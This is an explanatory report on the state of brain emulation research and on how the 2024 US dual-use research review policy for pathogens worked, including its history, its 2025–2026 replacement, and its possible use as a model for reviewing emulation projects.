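# US dual-use research review as a model for overseeing brain emulation research

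## What is brain emulation, and why might it need research review?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the structure and mechanisms of a particular nervous system closely enough to behave as it does, for the same reasons. Nobody has built a complete one, even of a worm. But neuroscientists have mapped the whole central nervous system of a fruit fly, a San Francisco company has advertised an "uploaded" fly, and some researchers expect accurate emulations of small animals within a decade. The worries are that an emulation might suffer and that what researchers learn by building one might speed up artificial intelligence. The US government already requires scientists to submit certain pathogen experiments for review because someone could use the results to cause harm, and that system is one possible model for reviewing emulation projects.

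### Emulation, simulation and brain-inspired AI

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the main recent survey of the field, takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs, by any method. An emulation must also reproduce the target's internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

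Brain-inspired AI is looser still, because its designers borrow a principle from neuroscience without trying to copy any particular brain. Usage is not entirely settled, even among specialists. Max Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that language models are in a sense brain simulators, but wrote in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, published the same year, that they are not. He consistently says that language models process information through a different architecture from the brain's and so are not emulations.

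A rule would be better with a sharper definition, and the survey's web version offers a possible one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a "minimal brain emulation" there as a model that includes approximately all the neurons, follows an accurate map of their synapses, represents different cell types, uses at least a simple spiking model of each neuron, and runs at the timescale on which neurons fire. Meeting this standard makes a model a candidate but does not show how accurate it is. The survey also defines "whole brain" inconsistently, as 90% of neurons in the full text and as 95% of neurons and of brain volume in the web version.

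### The work involved

To emulate a brain, researchers must first record neural activity in a living animal. Electrodes detect individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, but only from a few thousand cells at most. Researchers can also engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This method covers up to about a million cells in a mouse, but it is too slow to detect many individual spikes. Modelers need the recordings to set the model's parameters and then to test its predictions. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Although the worm is small, Schons points out that it twists so much that tracking its cells is harder than in some larger animals.

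The next step is to make a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. This destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its errors, which is called proofreading. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

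Finally, modelers write equations for the neurons and connect them according to the map. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a September 2026 essay by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, describes the usual method. The connectome becomes a matrix in which the entry at row *i* and column *j* counts the synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The number is positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The matrix lacks the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell, so modelers have to fit those values to recordings, take them from the literature or guess. Because a fly-sized model runs on consumer gaming hardware, the field is held back by missing data rather than by computing power.

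### How far the work has got

The neuron counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues; the other columns give the position in late 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete connectomes, the first from 1986 | Simulated worms with bodies that reproduce basic behaviors |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Draft of a whole brain, proofreading unfinished | Mostly single circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
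| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for the female brain and for the male brain and nerve cord | Whole-brain model of feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimeter of visual cortex | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter of cortex, almost none of it proofread | One simplified run at full neuron count, with inferred wiring |

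Most of the recent news has been about the fly. The FlyWire consortium published a map of the female brain, with 139,255 proofread neurons, in October 2024. A map of the male followed on September 3, 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of labor, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement by MRC LMB, the British laboratory that co-led the work. The neuron count is higher than the table's because the map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, through which the brain controls the body.

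Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a draft map of about 140,000 zebrafish neurons, together with recordings of activity from the same fish. Such paired data are rare, and modelers value them because they can check the wiring against what the cells did. The mouse project also has paired data, but only for a cubic millimeter of brain. Princeton University (2025) reported more than half a billion connections in that sample, which came from a mouse whose neurons researchers had recorded while it watched video clips. The whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Models of mouse cortex have reached 50,000 neurons according to Schons, and 230,000 according to the Allen Institute.

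One should not read much into the human entry, which by the definitions above is a hardware feasibility test. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. Schons explains that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot resolve single cells, and gave each model neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has.

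### The Eon fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete emulation to a virtual body. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and describes the work as an integration of existing parts. The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The body is a published physics model with 87 joints.

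The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes its response. A program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "go forward". The body moves, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, then walks on and eats.

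Much of the simulated fly's behavior does not come from the connectome. Its leg movements come from controllers that researchers had trained to imitate real flies. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect, say, turning speed, and used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons. Visual signals enter the brain model but barely affect behavior, and Eon calls them "decorative". Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. Mineault adds that every neuron in the underlying 2024 model has the same parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that even a minimal emulation represent different cell types.

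Critics went further. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a simulated worm connectome to a fly body and trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports the result along with the comments of Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, who said that any random network attached to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Another neuroscientist, Benjamin Cowley, named the control experiment that this calls for: scramble the connectome and see whether the behavior survives. Eon's post reports no such control. Shiu, who is Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the model is not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model". (He is also a co-author of the 2025 survey, which discloses his equity in the company.)

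Brunton's experiment removes walking as evidence of emulation, since a worm's wiring can also produce it. The experiment is less relevant to feeding and grooming, because the 2024 model already contained the path from sensory neuron to motor response for those behaviors, without a body or a trained controller. Schons reports that the model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The most defensible claim is therefore that wiring alone can recover a few reflex-like responses, which was known before the video.

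The male connectome set off a second wave of demonstrations in September. Gil (2026) reported in *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* that within days programmers had a simulated fly playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and judged that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer behind one, in which the fly plays a rhythm game, admitted overtraining it on a single song.

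### Cost and timing

Schons gives the most explicit forecasts, based on trends and on conversations with more than 50 researchers. He thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he thinks costs could be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay it until almost 2100. These forecasts are for generic brains assembled from many individuals' data, not copies of a particular person.

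The forecasts depend heavily on mapping becoming cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a rival method, calculated from those figures that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total. Schons now considers about $100 million and five years plausible for the mouse, thanks to better tracing software, a technique that swells tissue so that ordinary microscopes can resolve synapses, and E11's protein labels, which give neurons distinct colors. Elsewhere in the same essay, he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. He scales that up to about $100 billion for a human connectome alone at today's equipment prices. That is more than he allows for the entire human emulation, so his emulation estimate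 assumes that prices will keep falling.

The Allen Institute repeats the three-to-eight-year range, but this is not independent confirmation, because one of its investigators co-wrote the survey. The neuroscientist Forrest Collman, who worked on the mouse map, told The New York Times (2025) that mapping a human brain felt beyond what is possible and would not happen soon. Schons himself doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because researchers must still handle physical tissue, which they can do only as fast as the chemistry allows.

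### Two risks

Welfare risk is the chance that an emulation can suffer or otherwise be harmed, together with how bad and how widespread the harm would be. Emulation raises this concern in particular because it aims for fidelity. If certain mechanisms produce pain in an animal, a model that reproduces them might also reproduce the pain, and anyone with the file could run it many times. People already argue about virtual flies. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Braathen reasoned that a full copy of a fly's brain should in theory feel pleasure and pain, but after reading Eon's account doubted that the model was a full copy. Mineault flatly denies that today's virtual flies are conscious. The specialists' survey by Zanichelli and colleagues excludes ethics and consciousness.

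Capabilities spillover is knowledge, data or software from emulation research that makes AI systems more capable, whether or not anyone intended it. Research institutions tend to present this as a benefit. MRC LMB expects connectomics to spur brain-inspired AI, and the Allen Institute suggests that emulation may make AI more accurate and efficient at learning. Whether faster AI progress is a benefit or a danger is a separate dispute. Schons first took up emulation hoping to make AI safer by giving it something closer to human values, but has since become less sure this would work.

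### The comparison with dual-use review

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life sciences research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. Review under the 2024 US policy, which the government replaced in July 2026, was fairly simple. A published list of agents and experiments triggered review by a committee at the scientist's own institution, and projects that met stated criteria also went to the funder. This model is attractive for emulation because reviewers see a project before its results are public. The timing matters because others can build on published results quickly, as they did within days of the fly connectome's open release. But the policy's list concerns pathogens, so a counterpart for emulation would need its own triggers. It would also need reviewers who understand the field, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate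 that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to it. Adapting the DURC model to emulation is an exercise in institutional design, not commentary on a live policy proposal.

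## How was a proposal to be reviewed under the 2024 US policy?

Under the 2024 policy, scientists who wanted federal money for certain work on pathogens or toxins had to check their projects against two sets of conditions. A project that seemed to meet either set went to the institution's committee and then to the funder. The most dangerous projects also went to a panel at the funder's parent department. Passing a project to a higher level of review when it meets stated conditions is called escalation.

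The review process was hardly used, so most of what one can learn about it comes from its rules and the government's hypothetical examples. OSTP, the White House science office, published the policy in May 2024, to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, 2025, the president ordered officials to revise or replace it, and on May 7 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most research of this kind, withdrew its plan for applying it. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), the withdrawal notice, refers to the policy as "proposed". The 2026 policy then replaced it outright, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

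### Category 1

A project had to meet three conditions to fall under Category 1, which covered DURC (United States Government, 2024). It had to involve a listed biological agent or toxin. At least one of nine listed outcomes had to be "reasonably anticipated" or to have happened already. The institution or the funder also had to judge that the results were vulnerable enough to misuse for the work to count as DURC.

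Implementation guidance from the United States Government (2024) listed about 90 agents and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus, ricin and a bacterium that wilts potato plants. The list included everything that the federal "select agent" regulations already controlled, every pathogen in the highest of NIH's risk groups, and most of those in the second-highest. The exceptions included HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. According to the guidance, the excluded pathogens generally have several safeguards against them, such as multiple types of drug or low transmissibility.

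The nine outcomes, in plain terms, were to:

- make a pathogen spread more easily within or between species
- make a pathogen cause worse disease, or give a harmless microbe the ability to cause disease
- make a toxin more potent, or produce a new one
- make a pathogen or toxin more stable in the environment or easier to disperse
- change which species or tissues it affects
- make it harder to detect with standard methods
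- make it more resistant to drugs, vaccines or other interventions
- help it overcome immunity that people or animals already have
- make a population more susceptible to it.

Research involving a listed agent and a listed outcome fell in Category 1 only if it was also judged to pose a risk of misuse. The guidance illustrates this with a hypothetical project on yellow fever virus. One part studies how the virus might escape immunity from the existing vaccine, which falls in Category 1. Another part studies resistance to experimental drugs, and the committee might leave it out of Category 1 because yellow fever has no approved treatment that resistance could defeat.

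### Category 2

Category 2 covered research expected to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). A PEPP is a pathogen that experimenters have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity, so that it may pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security. This category also had three conditions, but the first relied on a description of the pathogen instead of a list. The work had to involve, or be reasonably likely to create, a pathogen with pandemic potential, which the policy defined as one that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease.

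The second condition was that the work would do at least one of four things. The first three were making the pathogen more transmissible in humans, making it more virulent in humans, and making it better able to evade human immunity. The fourth was generating, using, reconstituting or transferring either an eradicated or extinct pathogen with pandemic potential, such as smallpox, or a PEPP that researchers had already identified. Sending a sample of such a pathogen to another laboratory could be enough, even if nobody planned to alter it. The third condition, again a judgment of risk, was that the research could reasonably be expected to lead to the development, use or transfer of a PEPP, or of an extinct pathogen, that might pose a significant threat.

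The first condition was a description, so what it covered could change without anyone rewriting the policy. As a general benchmark, the United States Government guidance suggests asking whether each infected person would infect more than one other on average. It counts the original strain of the COVID-19 virus as having pandemic potential in early 2020, when hardly anyone was immune and there were no vaccines, but no longer by May 2024. Natural Ebola virus did not qualify either, because none of its outbreaks had reached pandemic scale, although a modified version might.

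Research on a single pathogen could fall into either category. H5N1 bird flu, for example, did not count as having pandemic potential in its natural form, because it rarely passes between people. Research likely to help it spread between people belonged in Category 2, while research likely to produce another listed outcome might belong in Category 1, because the virus threatens animals.

The main concern in Category 1 was that someone might misuse the knowledge, materials or methods the research produced, while in Category 2 it was that the pathogen itself might infect people through an accident or a deliberate release. A project that met the tests for both categories went through Category 2 review, but its safety plan also had to address misuse of the findings.

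### How likely is "reasonably anticipated"?

Both tests used the phrase "reasonably anticipated". The United States Government defined this to cover outcomes that people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they were not confident that the outcomes would occur. Outcomes that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. The policy did not put a number on either phrase.

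Under the United States Government guidance, an outcome does not have to be more likely than not to require review. In one example, experts think an experiment on a pandemic influenza virus will most likely weaken the virus but could make it more transmissible. The experiment needs Category 2 review because an accidental release of the more transmissible virus would have such serious consequences.

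Investigators had to consider the range of views that other experts would probably hold, though they did not have to poll their colleagues. They also had to treat any hypothesis they were testing as a possible result. A scientist testing whether a mutation increases transmission, for example, could not later claim not to have anticipated that it would. Experts could still honestly disagree about whether a 2% chance was non-trivial or highly unlikely, and an investigator who wanted to run the experiment had a reason to call it highly unlikely.

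### The investigator's check and the merit review

The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, first assessed whether the work met the first two conditions, the agent and the outcome. Others judged the risk. Investigators had to repeat the check throughout the project. If they concluded that the work did not meet the first two conditions for either category, they did not have to notify anyone.

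The initial check by investigators was the weakest point in the policy as written, because later reviewers mostly saw what investigators chose to refer to them. As safeguards, institutions had to train staff and make sure that investigators carried out the check, and funders could ask for more information about any proposal, though they would need some reason to ask.

An investigator who thought a project might be in scope said so in the grant application. The funder then carried out its usual merit review, in which experts judge the quality of the science. It asked the institution to assess the danger only if the proposal was still under consideration after merit review. NIH (2025) planned to make this request at its "Just-in-Time" stage, when it collects remaining paperwork from applicants it may fund.

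This order saved committees from reviewing proposals that had no chance of funding. But it also meant that no one formally assessed the risk until expert reviewers had endorsed the science and the funder was interested in paying for it.

### The institution's committee

The committee that did this work was the institutional review entity (IRE). The United States Government required at least five members, with enough authority to make sure that researchers followed the institution's rules. Between them, the members had to:

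- have broad enough expertise to assess the institution's research, including expertise in biosafety and containment
- know about pandemic pathogens, dual-use concerns and the relevant policies
- understand how to assess and manage risk.

IRE members who were involved in a project or had a direct financial interest in it could not take part in its review, except to answer questions. The institution had to publish the IRE's procedures, but not its minutes or the details of particular cases. The institution could set up a new committee to serve as the IRE, use its existing biosafety committee, or use a committee run by a neighboring institution or a company.

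The policy did not require the IRE to include an ethicist or anyone from outside the institution. It required ethics expertise only on the federal panels. An institution could therefore meet the membership rules with five of its own biologists and safety staff, if they had the necessary knowledge.

The IRE checked the investigator's assessment and then judged the risk. For misuse, the United States Government guidance suggests asking how directly someone could use the results to do harm, how much skill and equipment they would need, how new the information is, and whether treatments or other countermeasures exist. These questions are meant for discussion, and the guidance has no scoring system. It recommends a group with varied backgrounds so that debate exposes biases and hidden assumptions.

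The institution had to report the IRE's determination to the funder within 30 calendar days, even if the IRE had decided that the project was in neither category. The funder then checked the determination and could reach a different one. Investigators who disagreed with the IRE could appeal within their institution.

West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, predicted that the 2024 policy would substantially increase the number of projects needing at least an initial evaluation, partly because it covered small quantities of certain toxins that earlier rules had exempted. West works for an association of research universities and Bohn was president of a biosafety professionals' association, so they represented the people who would have had to do the work. They advised institutions to survey their researchers to find out who used the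 listed agents.

### The risk-benefit assessment and the mitigation plan

If a project was in either category, the IRE and the investigator wrote a risk-benefit assessment and a draft risk mitigation plan. The institution had to send the plan to the funder within 90 calendar days of the determination.

The United States Government guidance acknowledges that the benefits and risks of research are hard to compare, because both are uncertain and are rarely measured in the same units. It asks institutional review entities to consider who would benefit and when, who would bear the risk, and whether a less dangerous project could achieve the same thing. The risk mitigation plan might then change the design of an experiment, strengthen containment, or require the investigator to confirm, before starting, that existing drugs work against the agent.

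The plan also had to cover communication, with options ranging from publishing everything to publishing nothing. In between, researchers could delay publication, remove certain details, or share those details only with approved recipients. According to the guidance, settling this when the research is proposed is more effective than waiting until a paper is ready. Under the policy, IRE members were expected to understand that classifying a project as Category 1 or 2 did not mean it shouldn't be carried out or published.

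### The federal decision

From this point, the two categories were reviewed differently. A Category 1 project went to a panel at the funding agency whose members together had expertise in scientific research, biosafety, biosecurity, national security and ethics. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies could contribute relevant information. The funding agency then decided whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether to approve the plan. The final funding decision belonged to an official in the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the career civil service, or to a senior official with statutory responsibility for awards.

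A Category 2 project went to the funding agency's parent department, which for NIH was the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The department's panel needed a wider range of expertise, including public health preparedness, law enforcement and the development of drugs and vaccines. Its members had to come from offices that did not report directly to the head of the agency that might fund the project. This separation was harder at an agency such as the National Science Foundation, which has no parent department, and the policy allowed procedures to vary.

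The panel judged each Category 2 project against seven criteria:

1. An independent merit review has found the project scientifically sound.
2. An assessment has found that the potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
3. No feasible alternative would answer the same question equally well with less risk.
4. The investigator and institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
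5. The researchers are likely to communicate the results responsibly.
6. The type of funding allows continuing oversight and management of risk.
7. The research is ethically justifiable.

Under the third criterion, a safer method ruled out a riskier one only if it was both feasible and equally effective, so an investigator could defend the riskier method by showing that it would give a better answer. For the seventh criterion, the policy listed values to consider, including avoiding harm, justice, respect for persons and scientific freedom, but did not explain what to do when they conflict.

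If a project failed to meet the criteria, the panel had to recommend against funding it. Otherwise the panel could recommend funding the project as proposed, or on the condition that researchers modified certain experiments or took further precautions. Under the United States Government guidance, however, the funding agency made the final decision. If it intended to fund the project, it had to tell the panel at least 72 hours before funding began, and the department kept a record of any substantial departure from the panel's recommendations.

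The person who decided had to hold a higher rank than in Category 1. The policy called for an Assistant Secretary or equivalent, an official with statutory responsibility for awards, or a designee no lower than Deputy Assistant Secretary. NIH planned to let the institute or center offering the grant make the final decision, presumably under the second of these options. Escalation brought in more independent reviewers, but the organization that wanted to fund the work could still make the final decision.

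For both categories, federal reviewers were to finish their review within 90 calendar days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". The in-scope experiments could not start until the agency had approved the plan. Afterwards, investigators had to submit progress reports every year for Category 1 and every six months for Category 2, and the IRE had to review the plan at least once a year.

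### Unexpected results, emergencies and penalties

If ongoing work began to look as though it might belong in either category, the US government required the investigator to stop it, notify the funder and the institution, and refer it to the IRE. The work could resume only after the same assessments and approvals that a new proposal needed.

The halt rule made it easier to justify excluding "highly unlikely" outcomes from the initial review, because the policy could still deal with them if they occurred. But by the time an investigator stopped, the dangerous pathogen or information might already exist. The rule also relied on the investigator to recognize the problem and report it. For Category 2 research, the United States Government guidance allowed the department's panel to specify in advance which results would count as unexpected, such as a certain increase in a pathogen's ability to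 cause disease. If one occurred, the panel could decide whether to meet again.

The policy also provided for emergencies in which review might take too long. The secretary of a department that funded such research could exempt all proposals on a particular agent, from either category of review or from both. To do this, the secretary had to determine that:

- an actual or potential emergency made the research urgent
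- suspending review was necessary for an effective response
- the benefits of the waiver exceeded the risks.

Each waiver lasted 180 days, but the secretary could renew it as needed, and the policy set no limit on renewals. Other laws and safety rules still applied. A waiver would have removed this layer of review when many laboratories were likely to be starting work on the same dangerous pathogen. That is a significant loss of oversight, though it may be reasonable for the sake of a faster vaccine.

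An investigator or institution that failed to follow the policy could lose current funding and future federal funding opportunities, and the loss could extend to other life sciences research at the same institution. The policy itself set no fines or criminal penalties. Institutions had to report a failure within 30 days of becoming aware of it and describe what they had done to prevent another.

### A hypothetical influenza proposal

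Suppose a virologist at a US university wants to weaken a seasonal influenza virus for use in a vaccine. This scenario resembles one in the US government's guidance. The dates below are invented, as if NIH had carried out its plan and the 2024 policy had stayed in force.

| Date | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 5, 2025 | The virologist applies to NIH and reports that one experiment may be in Category 2 | None |
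| November 3, 2025 | After a good merit review, NIH asks for the dual-use documents | None |
| December 1, 2025 | The IRE places the experiment in Category 2 | None |
| December 12, 2025 | The university reports this to NIH | December 31, 30 days after the determination |
| February 27, 2026 | The university sends the risk-benefit assessment and draft plan | March 1, 90 days after the determination |
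| May 20, 2026 | The HHS panel recommends funding with conditions | May 28, 90 days after receipt, if practicable |
| May 26, 2026 | NIH tells the panel that it intends to fund the project | At least 72 hours before it starts to do so |
| June 1, 2026 | NIH approves the plan and funds the project | None |
| December 1, 2026 | The virologist submits the first progress report | Every six months |
| January 12, 2027 | An unexpected result brings another experiment into scope, and the virologist halts work | At once |

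Seasonal influenza did not usually need either type of review, so the virologist could easily have overlooked the issue. She aims to make the virus milder, but she realizes that the change she plans could also help it evade the immune system, which might make it more harmful while it remains just as contagious. She thinks other experts would regard this as unlikely but not highly unlikely. She therefore mentions it in her application, although she does not have to decide whether the experiment is in Category 2.

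The IRE has to judge whether the altered virus would be a PEPP. Research on H5N1 bird flu that fell short of Category 2 could still fall into Category 1, but ordinary seasonal influenza is not on the Category 1 list. The policy therefore requires no further review if the IRE decides that the altered virus would not be a PEPP and NIH agrees. In this case the IRE's members disagree at first, then conclude that the chance of a more dangerous virus is too large to dismiss.

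The draft plan strengthens containment and restricts who can see certain details of the results. The HHS panel spends most of its time on the third criterion, asking whether the virologist could learn as much from a virus that cannot reproduce. She argues that studying such a virus would answer her first question but not her second. The panel recommends that she do the safer experiment first and continue only if the results justify it. It also specifies a result that would bring the project back for discussion. NIH accepts these conditions and writes them into the grant terms.

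The process takes 210 days from NIH's request for documents to the award. It could take longer without breaking any rule, because the policy set no deadline for the IRE's determination and the federal limit was only a target. The ban on starting work applied only to the Category 2 experiment, but the whole grant had to wait because the department's review came before the funding decision.

In January 2027 a different experiment, which nobody had expected to be in scope, produces a virus that seems to spread more easily than the original. The virologist stops and notifies NIH and the university. The policy does not make clear whether she must halt the entire project or only that experiment, so she asks NIH. If the IRE finds that the new work is in scope, the university again has 90 days to send a plan, and the federal reviewers have another 90 days to consider it. She might therefore wait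 about six months after the IRE's finding to resume the experiment, if NIH allows it at all.

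## What came before the 2024 policy, and what replaced it?

The 2024 policy combined two older review systems, which the government had built in response to particular experiments and accidents. One used a list of agents, and the other used a description of a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy dropped both. Reviewers must now consider what an experiment might lead to, regardless of the microbe, and federal agencies may not fund the most dangerous experiments.

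### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice, even vaccinated ones, and people wondered whether the same change would work in smallpox. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, discussed this and similar cases in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) and proposed that scientists review seven kinds of "experiments of concern" before carrying them out. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change its hosts, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon.

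The committee wanted universities' biosafety committees to look at such experiments first, and a national board to advise on the general approach. The government set up a board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but had no policy requiring review for misuse until 2012. By then, a dispute over bird flu research had shown how awkward it is to start a review after the work is finished.

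H5N1 bird flu passed directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997, but there was no evidence that it spread between people, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. By 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could spread without contact. Kawaoka's team combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with the rest of the 2009 pandemic flu virus.

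By the time NSABB considered the papers, the viruses already existed and both teams had submitted to journals, so the only real choice left was how much to publish. In December 2011 NSABB advised the journals to leave out the methods. It changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers came out in full. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work from January 2012 until January 2013.

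### Two review systems, 2012–2017

The government issued its first policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) on March 29, 2012, while the bird flu papers were still in dispute. Federal agencies had to check their portfolios for projects that used any of 15 listed agents and toxins and could be expected to have any of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more transmissible. If a project met both criteria, the agency judged whether someone could readily misuse the results. If so, it worked out a risk mitigation plan with the researchers. A companion policy, published in the Federal Register in September 2014, had research institutions do the first review through an institutional review entity (IRE), starting a year later.

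A biologist could apply the first part of this test in a minute. But the list included no coronaviruses, and the only flu viruses on it were highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 strain. A laboratory could therefore make the SARS virus or ordinary seasonal flu more contagious without DURC review.

In the summer of 2014, attention turned from misuse to accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus on NIH's campus. That fall the government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The SARS and MERS viruses are coronaviruses, which the DURC list had left out.

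U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an informal group of NIH scientists who gave guidance on which projects the pause covered. NIH decided that experiments with hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside its definition of the research covered, though some of the viruses later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice with human genes. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group with a clear position in the debate over these experiments, but its account does show that the funder's own staff were interpreting the definition in private, which is a structural problem.

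Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. In 2016 NSABB proposed extra oversight for the small subset of this research that could create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen capable of causing a human pandemic. OSTP turned the proposal into guidance for federal departments in January 2017, and the pause ended that December when HHS adopted its own version. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms control specialists, saw the HHS rules as the end of six years of debate over the H5N1 experiments. They thought the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak.

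The 2017 framework, which had no list of agents, required department-level review before funding for any project likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", the forerunner of the PEPP. The DURC policies remained in force, so an H5N1 project might need both kinds of review. The 2024 policy turned the two systems into Category 1 and Category 2 and widened both. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticized the government's approach, gave the new policy an A minus and found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance. He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

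### Executive Order 14292

President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) on May 5, 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was to take effect. Institutions had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In the order, the president accused the previous administration of lax oversight at home and of approving research funding in China. He also cited COVID-19, whose origin scientists still dispute.

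Agencies had to end funding for DGOF research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. They had to suspend it in the United States. OSTP had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and the order required the new version to have more independent oversight, audits, penalties, better public information and a clearly defined scope. OSTP also had 180 days to produce a strategy for research that is not federally funded.

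The order defined DGOF research as work on a disease-causing agent or toxin that could have "significant societal consequences" and that sought or achieved any of seven outcomes. These outcomes match the seven effects in the 2012 policy almost word for word, but the order dropped the list of agents. It also did not define "significant societal consequences", so it gave no clear way to separate work on a common, treatable infection from work on a possible pandemic virus.

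Several experts quickly objected to this, telling *Science* that the wording was vague and broad enough to stop fairly safe, useful studies, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, though Lipsitch gave the order cautious support. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, welcomed some of the measures but warned that the order threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

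### The rules from May 2025 to July 2026

The order did not itself repeal the 2024 policy, so it was unclear what institutions should do in the meantime. On May 7, NIH withdrew its plan for implementing the policy and stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research.

On June 18 NIH ended support for DGOF research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support everywhere else. The suspension also covered collaborations that received no NIH money. NIH refused to consider exceptions, although the order let agency heads make them if they reported them to OSTP. Grant holders had until June 30 to search their work for DGOF research that NIH had missed.

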